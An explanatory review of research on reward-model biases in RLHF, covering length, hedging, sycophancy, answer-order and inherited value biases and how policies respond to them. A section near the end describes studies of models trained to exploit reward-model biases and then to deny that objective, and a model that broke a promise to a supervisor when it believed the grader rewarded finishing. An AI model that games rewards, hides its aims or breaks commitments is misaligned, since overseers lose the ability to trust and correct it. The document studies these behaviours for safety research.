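Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran similar tests on five reward models, four of them at or near the top of current benchmarks. Three of those four come from the second version of Skywork's training pipeline and differ in their base model, and the other comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, included as a contrast.

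To test for length bias, the team asked a small Llama model to solve school mathematics problems 100 times each, then kept one correct solution (about 171 words) and one incorrect solution (about 184 words) per problem. The same model lengthened the correct solution to 477 words on average. Each reward model then compared the incorrect solution with the short correct one and with the long correct one. If length had no effect of its own, the reward model would pick the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

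They tested hedging by putting a phrase that admits uncertainty in front of the correct answer. For answer order, they moved the correct option to different places in the question. For agreement with the user, they took questions the reward model got right and added a user message suggesting a wrong answer. The first two result columns below show the percentage-point change in how often the reward model picks the correct answer.

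| Reward model | Lengthening the correct answer | Hedging the correct answer | Favoured place among the options | Sides with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | −9.4 | Last | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 | First | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −23.1 | First | 24% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −7.5 | −27.1 | First | 31% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −25.0 | −22.6 | First | 58% |

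The direction of the length bias differs between reward models. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the two solutions were of similar length, but it picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was long. The other four reward models lost accuracy as the correct solution got longer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for wordy answers, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected.

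On ordinary answers from RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, all five reward models still score longer answers higher, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. These correlations don't show that the models reward length itself, since four of the five penalize it when correctness is fixed. The longer answers in the benchmark may be better, or the reward models may treat length differently in mathematics and in conversation. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which were trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, favoured longer answers to everyday questions. A length bias measured on one kind of question therefore may not hold on another.

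The most widely shared bias is a penalty for hedging. Hedging lowers the score of a correct answer with all five reward models, and it usually lowers the score of a wrong answer too. On the mathematics questions, the four newer models scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the confident version in only 1–6% of cases. A policy trained on such a reward can therefore score higher by sounding certain even when it is wrong.

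Fein and colleagues describe two biases that earlier work on reward models had not documented. The first is sensitivity to answer order. On mathematics questions that listed the options in a sentence, accuracy differed by 4 to 37 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the difference was only about 2 to 3 points for the four newer models.

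The second is sensitivity to particular models' writing styles. To measure it, the team computed how probable an answer's text is under one language model, per byte, and subtracted the median for nine others. A high result means the answer reads more like that model's writing than like the others'. They did this for 4,800 answers and ten language models, then correlated the results with each reward model's scores. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative.

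This test is weaker than the paired ones because it doesn't control for answer quality. If one language model writes better answers, even an accurate reward model will give higher scores to text that resembles its writing. The finding still matters for reward-model swaps, because a policy from a favoured family could gain or lose reward for its writing style alone.

The team also showed that some of these biases occupy a simple place inside the reward model. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and computes the score from it. They averaged h over answers with a feature and over answers without it, took the difference as a direction p of length 1, and removed that direction from every answer:

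h_new = h − (p · h) p

With the length direction removed, the Allen Institute model picked the long correct solution 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%. Removing the hedging direction brought the penalty for hedging from 9–31 points to within 4 points of zero in every reward model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% in the worst case.

This method did not fix the bias toward agreeing with the user. For the Allen Institute model on mathematics, removing the agreement direction raised the rate of siding with wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%. It also reduced how often a correct suggestion led the model to get right a question it had previously got wrong, from 96% to 28%. Fein and colleagues infer that the reward models represent agreement together with useful information, since a user's suggestion is often right.

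### Biases inherited from the base model

Paired tests find only the biases that somebody has thought to test. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* uses exhaustive token search, which needs no list of suspected biases. The researchers take a question that calls for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", score every token in the reward model's vocabulary as the answer, and rank the tokens by score. In earlier work by the same group, a Gemma-based reward model ranked variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one ranked variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

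The team measured this using word lists that psychologists had compiled for agency (success, skill, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship). They scored 263 such words on 54 prompts with ten leading reward models. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On prompts that asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as expected if the scores reflect what the words mean and not how common they are. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the top ten words included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based ones.

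The split exists before any preference training. The pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B already assign probabilities to these words in the same pattern. The team also compared pairs of finished language models directly, using the idea behind DPO that a log-ratio of probabilities acts as a reward. If one model gives a token probability p and the other gives it q, the token's score is

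½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The first factor gives low scores to words that neither model is likely to produce. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million, the log-ratio is large, at 6.9, but the score is only about 0.0000035. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

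A controlled experiment then tested whether preference data can remove the difference. The researchers trained reward models from the small instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. They used either the 77,000 Skywork pairs or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, and saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps. On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four copies, and then stayed the same for the remaining two thirds of training. The source of the data made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the Llama- and Gemma-based models close together. Even then, reward models built on Qwen still differed from both.

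The gap that persisted after more than 630,000 preferences may come from how those particular reward models were trained. Their developers used a method that deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which could preserve its leanings too.

These results concern one-word answers, and the controlled experiment used models of only 2 and 3 billion parameters. A reward model that ranks "Freedom" above "Love" might still score two ordinary paragraphs the same. The earlier work found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but those answers came from a search for high-scoring strings, not from a policy. The main experiments tested only the reward models, so they don't measure how much of the difference a trained policy would show.

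### Why a swap within one family is a weak test

In Fein and colleagues' figures, the Skywork model built on Llama, the Skywork model built on Qwen 8B, and the Allen Institute model all penalize hedging by 23 to 27 points. If a team trained a policy against each of them and the policy stopped expressing doubt every time, the reward alone could explain the result, so the team could not conclude from the swaps that RLHF itself makes language models overconfident. Averaging the three into an ensemble would not help either.

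Swapping one Llama-based reward model for another would likewise miss a bias inherited from Llama, so a good set of reward models varies the data and the base model separately. With two base models and two datasets, the experimenter trains four reward models, one for each combination, and measures the bonus each one gives a feature. The following numbers are invented.

| Bonus for long answers | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
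|---|---|---|
| Llama | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Gemma | +1.1 | +0.3 |

Changing the dataset lowers the bonus by 0.8, while changing the base model moves it by only 0.1, so this bias comes from the data. A team that swapped Llama for Gemma but kept the first dataset would have found nearly the same bonus with both and might have attributed it to the policy. The controlled experiment on Llama and Gemma nearly follows this design, but there the base model mattered more than the source of the data.

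A behaviour can even spread under several reward models when none of them favours it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) prepared a policy whose better answers tended to contain a particular marker word and whose poorer answers usually did not. They then ran best-of-N selection with four strong reward models unconnected to the policy. On matched pairs with similar content, these reward models scored the answer with the word higher only 13–30% of the time, so the word itself counted against an answer. Among the policy's own answers, however, all four gave higher average scores to those with the word, and the word became more common as N grew.

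The scores from one of the four, a Skywork model, show why. In the matched pairs, answers with the word scored about 4.5 points lower on average. Among the policy's own answers, those with the word scored about 31 points higher because they were much better than those without it. In a test with reward models trained on the policy's own answers, Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without the word equally good, and the word no longer spread.

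The word spread under four unrelated reward models because the starting policy already linked it to good answers. An experimenter who saw this would suspect the training procedure or a shared reward bias, but the paired test rules out a bias towards the word, and best-of-N does not train the policy. The same could happen with length if a policy's careful answers tend to be longer than its careless ones. Comparing the quality of the starting policy's samples with and without the feature would reveal such a link. Hahm and colleagues built the link between the word and good answers on purpose, and they consider it an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training.

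### Editing the reward and training again

Paired tests show what a reward model favours, but a policy may not learn to exploit it. Testing that requires a swap between two reward models that differ only in the bias. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, come close to this by changing only the reward head, the final layer that turns the hidden state into a score:

r = w · h + b

The network that computes h stays the same, so the original and edited reward models share a base model, preference data and everything else before the last step.

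The method first learns to recognise seven features in h: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. It does so from natural differences between answers and, for all but hedging, from rewrites that add or remove the feature. For each feature it estimates a direction C along which h moves as the feature grows. It then weakens the reward head along that direction:

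w_new = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C

The fraction measures how much the score depends on the direction. λ sets how much of that dependence to remove, and λ = 1 removes all of it.

Suppose the head w is (2, 1) and the second number responds only to length, so C is (0, 1). A long answer with h = (1, 3) scores 2 + 3 = 5, and a better short answer with h = (1.2, 1) scores 2.4 + 1 = 3.4. With λ = 1, the head becomes (2, 0), so the long answer scores 2 and the short answer scores 2.4.

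Liu and colleagues choose λ for each feature on held-out preference pairs, so that accuracy falls by no more than a set amount. For a new dataset, the method chooses which edits to apply without using preference labels. It ranks the seven features by how strongly the scores vary with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. The fuller version combines up to four edits. In 89% of trials, using 100 unlabeled examples led to the same choice as using the full dataset. The method can only correct biases in features listed in advance, whereas exhaustive token search can find unexpected ones.

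They tested the edits on five reward models. One of the benchmarks contains 1,000 real pairs in which people preferred an answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The unedited reward models picked the preferred answer only 32.8% of the time on average, and the edits raised this to 50.8%. A score below 50% is weaker evidence of a flaw than it seems, because the benchmark leaves out every pair in which people chose the longer answer. A reward model that follows people's average taste for length would therefore also score below 50%.

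For the policy experiment, Liu and colleagues used one of the five reward models, which was built on Mistral 7B. They trained two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO against the original and edited versions of this reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the answers for quality on a scale from 1 to 10, and for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy, where lower is better.

| Policy | Reward | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
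|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Qwen's answers grew by 57 words with the original reward and by 11 with the edited one, so about four fifths of the extra length depended on the part of the reward head that the edit removed. Llama's answers grew by 17 words with the original reward and shrank by 10 with the edited one. Sycophancy rose in both policies under the original reward and fell below its starting level under the edited one.

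Weaker training probably doesn't explain these differences. GRPO's normalization removes any difference in score scale, and quality improved at least as much under the edited reward as under the original for Qwen, and about equally for Llama. The starting policy also matters, since the same original reward lengthened Qwen's answers more than three times as much as Llama's.

The experiment can't show which of the combined edits caused the effect, because length, verbosity and formatting may all affect the word count. The table gives one figure per condition and no spread between training seeds. Differences as small as 0.08 against 0.04 in sycophancy could therefore come from the seed, although both policies moved in the same direction. The choice of reward model may also make the method look more effective than it is. The Mistral model scored lowest of the five on the benchmark of plainer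 answers, at 20.3%, so it had more bias to remove than a better reward model would have.

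## Changes that appear under very different rewards

A change that appears under rewards with nothing in common would be direct evidence of a policy-side tendency. Reward models rarely meet that condition, since most learn from preference data and many share a base model. A rule written in code, such as one that counts the nouns in an answer, comes closer because it involves no labelers or base model. Random scores, which serve as a control for the training procedure, come closer still because they contain no information about the answers.

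### Twenty rules and one starting policy

Hamidieh and colleagues needed a set of trained policies for PoEM, their method of combining existing policies, so they trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, 20 times with GRPO and a KL penalty. Each run used a different rule as its reward. The rules score features such as formality, sentence length, variety of vocabulary, and how often an answer addresses the reader as "you".

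The team used log-ratios to measure how training changed each policy's behaviour. An answer's log-ratio is the natural logarithm of its probability after training divided by its probability before. A log-ratio of 0.7 means that training doubled the answer's probability, and −0.7 means that it halved it. They computed log-ratios and rule scores for 2,400 of the starting policy's answers, then subtracted the average for each prompt.

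To count how many different ways the 20 policies had changed, they used the effective rank. It splits the total variation into independent directions, where direction i accounts for a share pᵢ, and computes

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four directions with 25% each give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

The following invented example has two rules, two policies and four answers to one prompt.

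| Answer | Score for formality | Score for long sentences | Log-ratio, policy trained on formality | Log-ratio, policy trained on long sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, long sentences | +1 | +1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Formal, short sentences | +1 | −1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Informal, long sentences | −1 | +1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Informal, short sentences | −1 | −1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The two sets of scores are unrelated, so their effective rank is 2. The two sets of log-ratios have a correlation of 0.92, and a single direction accounts for 96% of their variation, so their effective rank is about 1.2. Both policies learned mainly to replace informal answers in short sentences with formal answers in long ones, although each rule scores only one of these two features.

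The real policies showed a milder form of this pattern. Their log-ratios varied along about half as many effective directions as the rules' scores did. The weight changes from different runs were nearly orthogonal, so each run adjusted a different combination of parameters. This is weak evidence of different behaviour, because unrelated directions in a space of many thousands of parameters are almost always nearly orthogonal.

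The gap in effective rank between the scores and the log-ratios is more informative. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy's log-ratio is the reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. Perfect training would therefore give the log-ratios the same effective rank as the scores, apart from the effect of GRPO's rescaling within each prompt. The gap comes from the training residual ε, so real training blurred many of the distinctions between the rules.

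That isn't enough to show a common tendency, because effective rank ignores sign. If the second policy in the example had moved the opposite way, towards informal answers in short sentences, the effective rank would still be 1.2. The 20 policies may therefore move along a few shared lines, with the direction of each policy's movement depending on the reward. A policy-side tendency would move them all in the same direction.

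Answer length may also explain part of the similarity. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, and on the starting policy's own answers this sum tends to become more negative as answers get longer, whatever the training changed. Two policies that changed in unrelated ways could therefore look alike on a mixture of long and short answers.

The rules still mattered a great deal. The team left out one policy at a time and tried to predict it by combining the other 19. For 9 of the 20 rules, the other policies' log-ratios explained at least a moderate share of the rule's scores, and the combination recovered a median of 55% of the reward RL had gained. For the other 11, the median was 22%.

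### Ten public reward models

Hamidieh and colleagues also trained ten policies with PPO from the same starting model, each on a public reward model from a different group. They fitted each policy's log-ratios as a weighted sum of the other nine policies' log-ratios, and each reward model's scores as a weighted sum of the other nine reward models' scores. On prompts not used for fitting, the other policies explained a median of 88% of the variation in a policy's log-ratios, while the other reward models explained 50% of the variation in a reward model's scores. In all ten cases, the policy's log-ratios were easier to predict than its reward model's scores.

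This result is weaker evidence for a policy-side explanation than the result from the rules. The public reward models come from different developers, but they may share preferences because they were trained on similar data about human preferences, and at least two were built on Llama models. About half of the training prompts were harmful requests, for which many reward models probably favour similar refusals. If the shared preferences are easier for a policy to learn than those specific to each reward model, the ten policies will end up more alike than the ten rewards even if the policy side contributes nothing.

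A rule that counts conjunctions and a rule that counts bullet points measure unrelated features. Some of the 20 rules overlap, since formality, readability and average word length all depend on how long the words are. But that overlap also lowers the effective rank of the scores, so it can't by itself explain why the log-ratios have a lower rank than the scores.

For the public reward models, the gap in effective directions between the log-ratios and the rewards also depends on the answers examined. It narrowed on the trained policies' own answers, where the log-ratios had about 6 effective directions and the rewards about 8. In a separate set of four reward models that rank high on RewardBench, the log-ratios had fewer effective directions than the rewards only on the starting policy's answers.

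One comparison is evidence against a large change common to all the runs. Hamidieh and colleagues measured the KL divergence of the policy trained on the Skywork reward model from the starting policy and from each of the other nine trained policies. All nine were farther from it than the starting policy was. If every run had made the same large change and a small individual one, the trained policies would be closer to each other than to the starting policy. Roughly, each of the nine runs changed its policy more in ways particular to that run than in ways it shared with the Skywork run. A weighted combination of the nine, however, recovered 60% of the Skywork policy's reward gain and was slightly closer to that policy than the starting policy was.

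### How much a second seed changes

Hamidieh and colleagues repeated some runs with a second seed to measure how much chance alone changes a policy. For rewards that combined several rules, the second run's reward gain differed from the first's by a median of about 12% under GRPO and 17% under DPO.

The noise between runs is larger when comparing behaviour than when comparing reward alone. The team repeated the run on the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and also combined five policies trained on smaller reward models from the same family. On 325 of 347 prompts, the combined policy behaved more like the first run than the repeat did, probably because averaging five policies cancels some of the changes peculiar to one run.

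### Three explanations

Hamidieh and colleagues offer three explanations for why policies vary less than the rewards that trained them:

- RL may move a starting policy along certain directions whatever the reward.
- The starting policy may have only a few behaviours that are easy to amplify.
- Different rewards may share useful behaviours.

The cause is the training procedure in the first explanation, the starting policy in the second, and something in the rewards in the third. The first two causes are on the policy side.

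The team repeated the 20 rules with DPO and again found fewer effective directions in the log-ratios than in the scores. Because DPO and GRPO are such different procedures, a quirk of GRPO is unlikely to be the whole cause. But both sets of policies started from the same model, so a limited starting policy remains a plausible explanation. The team did not test it by repeating the experiment from several starting policies.

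Hamidieh and colleagues also used a very small model and a fixed set of training prompts, and they have not explored larger models or longer training. If training first strengthens the behaviours that are easiest to reach, longer runs might separate the policies further. Most importantly for length and flattery, they did not test whether their method predicts a reward's unintended effects. The shared directions could include a drift towards longer or more flattering answers, or only ordinary matters of style.

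### Rewards that contain no information

Training on random rewards changes a policy in practice, although at the ideal optimum it would leave the starting policy unchanged. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. The model also more often wrote out its reasoning as Python-like code without running it. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of such answers rose from about 65% before training to over 90% after training on uninformative rewards. Llama and OLMo models did not show the same gains in accuracy.

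Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the clip in GRPO, which they think amplifies whatever the model already strongly prefers. To see how this could happen, suppose the clip takes effect once a token's probability has changed by 20% of its starting value. A token that starts at 90% can't rise that much, so the clip never limits an upward push, but it does limit a downward push at 72%. Many random rewards would push the token up and down equally often, but the clip would limit only the downward pushes.

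*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate over this explanation and finds it unresolved. One rival explanation is contamination, meaning the test problems were in the model's pretraining text. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 contest. Another explanation is that the clip's effect is too small to matter, and that stronger models gain because fewer of their answers are wrong, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

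The shift towards code depends on the starting policy, and an informative reward can override it. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, rewarding correct answers made code less common, while random rewards had no significant effect. Llama almost never reasoned in code before or after training.

The results also depend on the training prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and versions of OLMo 3 on random rewards, using either about 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 varied ones. The Qwen model improved with the mathematics prompts, but with the varied prompts it improved only slightly on MATH and got worse on AMC, another mathematics benchmark.

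The same random rewards damaged OLMo 3 in two different ways. With 10,000 varied prompts, the SFT version's word choice became much more random at around step 400, and its scores on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed together. With 100 mathematics prompts, the model became slightly more certain, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32%. Its general knowledge and instruction following scores fell by only 2 or 3 points. Clay and colleagues conclude that training on a narrow set of prompts strengthens whatever the model was already likely to answer, which helps if those answers are mostly right. The same uninformative reward therefore changed the model in different directions depending on the starting policy and the prompts.

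### Identical answers and identical rewards

In these experiments each policy generates its own answers, so two starting policies also train on different data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed that difference. It used two saved copies of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from after 5 billion more tokens of a mixture with more task-focused text. Each copy generated a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems. Both copies then trained on both sets with the same random rewards, in 16 matched runs of 500 updates each.

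| Copy that wrote the answers | Copy that trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best run's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from either set of answers. Contamination can't fully explain the gains, because the problems were newly generated. The two copies received the same answers and rewards, so the difference between them must come from the state of the network when training began.

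Gains varied widely between runs. When the later copy trained on the earlier copy's answers, its average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points, but its best run gained 66.5. The other 15 runs gained less than half a point each on average, so that row's average comes almost entirely from one lucky run. When the later copy trained on its own answers, the average without the best run is still almost 12 points, so the effect there is more widespread.

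In ordinary random-reward training, where each copy generated fresh answers as it learned, the later copy gained 26.8 points on average, because four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. Mao and colleagues repeated this with twelve copies saved over the following stage of training. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points for only three copies. A starting policy may therefore be able to learn something under random rewards but not do so reliably. A behaviour that rises in most seeds is much better evidence of a policy-side tendency than a large average that depends on a few seeds.

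Mao and colleagues also replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step, some runs of a copy that began at 20.5% accuracy reached up to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no measurement exceeded 23%. The instruction was enough to bring out a way of answering that training could strengthen, even with meaningless questions and random scores.

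### A policy that pursues whatever reward models favour

All these tests assume that a policy-side tendency is a particular behaviour, such as writing code or long answers. A policy could instead learn the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. Its behaviour would then change with the reward, even though the cause is in the policy.

In 2025, Anthropic deliberately built a model with a hidden objective to test whether auditors could uncover it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reproduced the model with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, answers that recommend films, and health advice that doesn't send people to a doctor.

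The team then generated several answers to each prompt, some under instructions to exploit the biases, and scored each answer by how many of the applicable biases it exploited. They used DPO to train the model to prefer the high-scoring answers. To hold out five biases, they removed every example that a classifier judged relevant to any of them. After DPO, the model exploited both the held-out biases and the trained ones more often. Further training taught it to deny the objective. It then almost never confessed under automated questioning, but it still exploited the biases.

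Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers, by contrast, increased the use of the trained biases but reduced the use of the held-out ones below its level before fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias was relevant and the answer didn't use it. Supervised fine-tuning copies those answers, so the model learns not to use the bias. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, and if neither uses the held-out bias, that difference still favours exploiting biases in general.

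The invented documents had already described the held-out biases to the model. A stricter test used news articles, one of which mentioned a reward-model preference the model had never seen. The Llama model adopted such preferences only slightly more often than preferences attributed to other people, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. In the original work on a version of Claude Haiku, that difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The evidence for a general aim is stronger in the original than in the replication.

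A reward swap would misclassify a model whose general aim is to do whatever it believes reward models favour. Suppose reward model A overrates chocolate in recipes and reward model B overrates film recommendations. If the policy learns these biases during training, chocolate will appear only under A and film recommendations only under B. The experimenter will record two reward-model artifacts and replace both reward models, and the policy will then find the replacements' quirks. If the policy instead relies on what it learned from documents about reward models, chocolate will appear under both reward models, and the experimenter will look for chocolate recipes in the supervised fine-tuning data, again without identifying the general aim.

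An experimenter can detect reward-seeking by changing what the model believes about the reward while leaving the reward itself alone. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described an automated grader that rewards finishing a task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

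A copy from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early copy, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late copy's behaviour therefore depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward, rather than on a fixed habit of breaking promises. In tests on neutral coding-style choices, the model also became more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences during training, while conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, had roughly the same effect throughout.

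Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in most cases but was less reliable for a model trained to please users. They can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents affects the results. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mainly coding, so it is still unclear how much chat models trained with RLHF respond to their beliefs about a reward model.

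## Length inflation

Length is the easiest side effect of RLHF to measure because it only requires counting tokens. Singhal and colleagues changed the PPO procedure in some runs and the reward model in others, then compared how long the answers became.

### Three datasets and one 7B model

They used three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, compared by people. For Stack, they used 100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange and treated the answer with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD supplied 40,000 pairs. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, one under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the other reply counts as preferred.

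For each dataset, the team trained a reward model based on Llama-7B, then used PPO to train a public SFT model of the same size against it. Average answer length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

Length limits affected these figures. The test cut answers off at 256 tokens, so nearly every answer from the trained Stack policy must have hit the limit, and the team reports that this policy tended to write without end. The 54-token increase on Stack therefore understates the effect. On WebGPT, the limit during training was 156 tokens, yet the trained policy averaged 230 at test time. The training limit may have caused part of that growth, because a policy whose long answers are always cut off at token 156 gets no training in ending them.

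### Non-length reward gain

PPO raised the reward on all three datasets, and the reward models gave longer answers higher scores. To find out how much of the gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after PPO into bins 20 tokens wide. Within each bin, they subtracted the average reward before PPO from the average reward after it. They then averaged these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, to get the non-length reward gain, which estimates how much the reward rose among answers of similar length.

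Here is an invented example with ten answers before PPO and ten after.

| Length | Answers before | Average reward before | Answers after | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–119 tokens | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 200–219 tokens | 2 | 1.0 | 8 | 1.1 |

The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.92, a gain of 0.72, but the gains within the two bins are only 0.2 and 0.1. Each bin holds ten answers in total, so the two gains have equal weight and the non-length reward gain is their average, 0.15, or 21% of the overall gain. The remaining 79% comes from the policy writing long answers more often.

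In the real runs, the non-length share was 2% on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues attribute the high share on Stack partly to the length limit, since answers that start near the limit can't gain much reward by getting longer.

The measure has two weaknesses. First, on WebGPT and Stack, the answers from before and after PPO barely overlapped in length, so few bins contained enough of both for a good comparison. The team therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together, and got shares of 15%, 57% and 19%. Second, if a policy learns to improve its answers in a way that also lengthens them, such as by adding a useful example to each, the answers move to a longer bin and the measure attributes their higher reward to length.

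### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, set to 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. On WebGPT, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens score 0.5.

The team judged quality with AlpacaFarm, which simulates human raters with 12 annotators built on OpenAI models. The annotators compared each policy's answers with the starting policy's on 500 prompts, so a 50% win rate means no difference. As a control without any training, the team sampled eight answers per prompt from the starting policy and kept the longest.

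| Method | WebGPT: tokens, win rate | Stack: tokens, win rate | RLCD: tokens, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO, length reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

With 500 prompts, the sampling error of a win rate is about 2 points, so these tests show no reliable difference between the learned reward models and a reward calculated from length by a formula.

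On Stack, the judge may simply favor long answers, since picking the longest of eight achieved nearly the whole improvement. Judges of this kind have a bias toward length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that correcting the AlpacaEval benchmark for answer length raised its agreement with the human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

On WebGPT and RLCD, the judge's preference for longer answers can't explain the gains of the policy trained on the length reward. The longest-of-eight answers were longer than that policy's answers but won only about half of their comparisons. On WebGPT, the policy wrote just 18 tokens more than the starting policy and still won 56%. PPO therefore improved something other than length, even though the reward measured only length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty stopped the policy from padding its answers with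 repetition, so it had to add descriptive content instead. The weaker results without the penalty fit this idea. Alternatively, PPO may improve answers whatever the reward, for example by making careless answers rarer. The team did not include a run with random rewards, which would have tested this.

### Changing PPO and changing the reward model

The team tried four changes to PPO. They tripled the KL penalty, rescaled the reward by its running mean and standard deviation, subtracted a length penalty from the reward, and left overlong answers out of the updates.

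They also tried three changes to the reward model's training data. In the first, they removed pairs until the preferred answer was longer by any given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. In the second, they added pairs that contrast an answer to the prompt with an answer to some other prompt, which teaches the reward model to value relevance. In the third, they kept only the half of the data on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

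The table gives the average length, with the win rate against standard PPO in brackets. A dash marks a combination with no reported result. For the changes to PPO, a dash means that the reward failed to rise.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| None (standard PPO) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| **PPO** | | | |
| Triple KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
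| Rescaled reward | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72 (44%) |
| Overlong answers left out | 127 (48%) | – | – |
| **Reward model** | | | |
| Length-balanced pairs | – | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Mismatched answers added | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |
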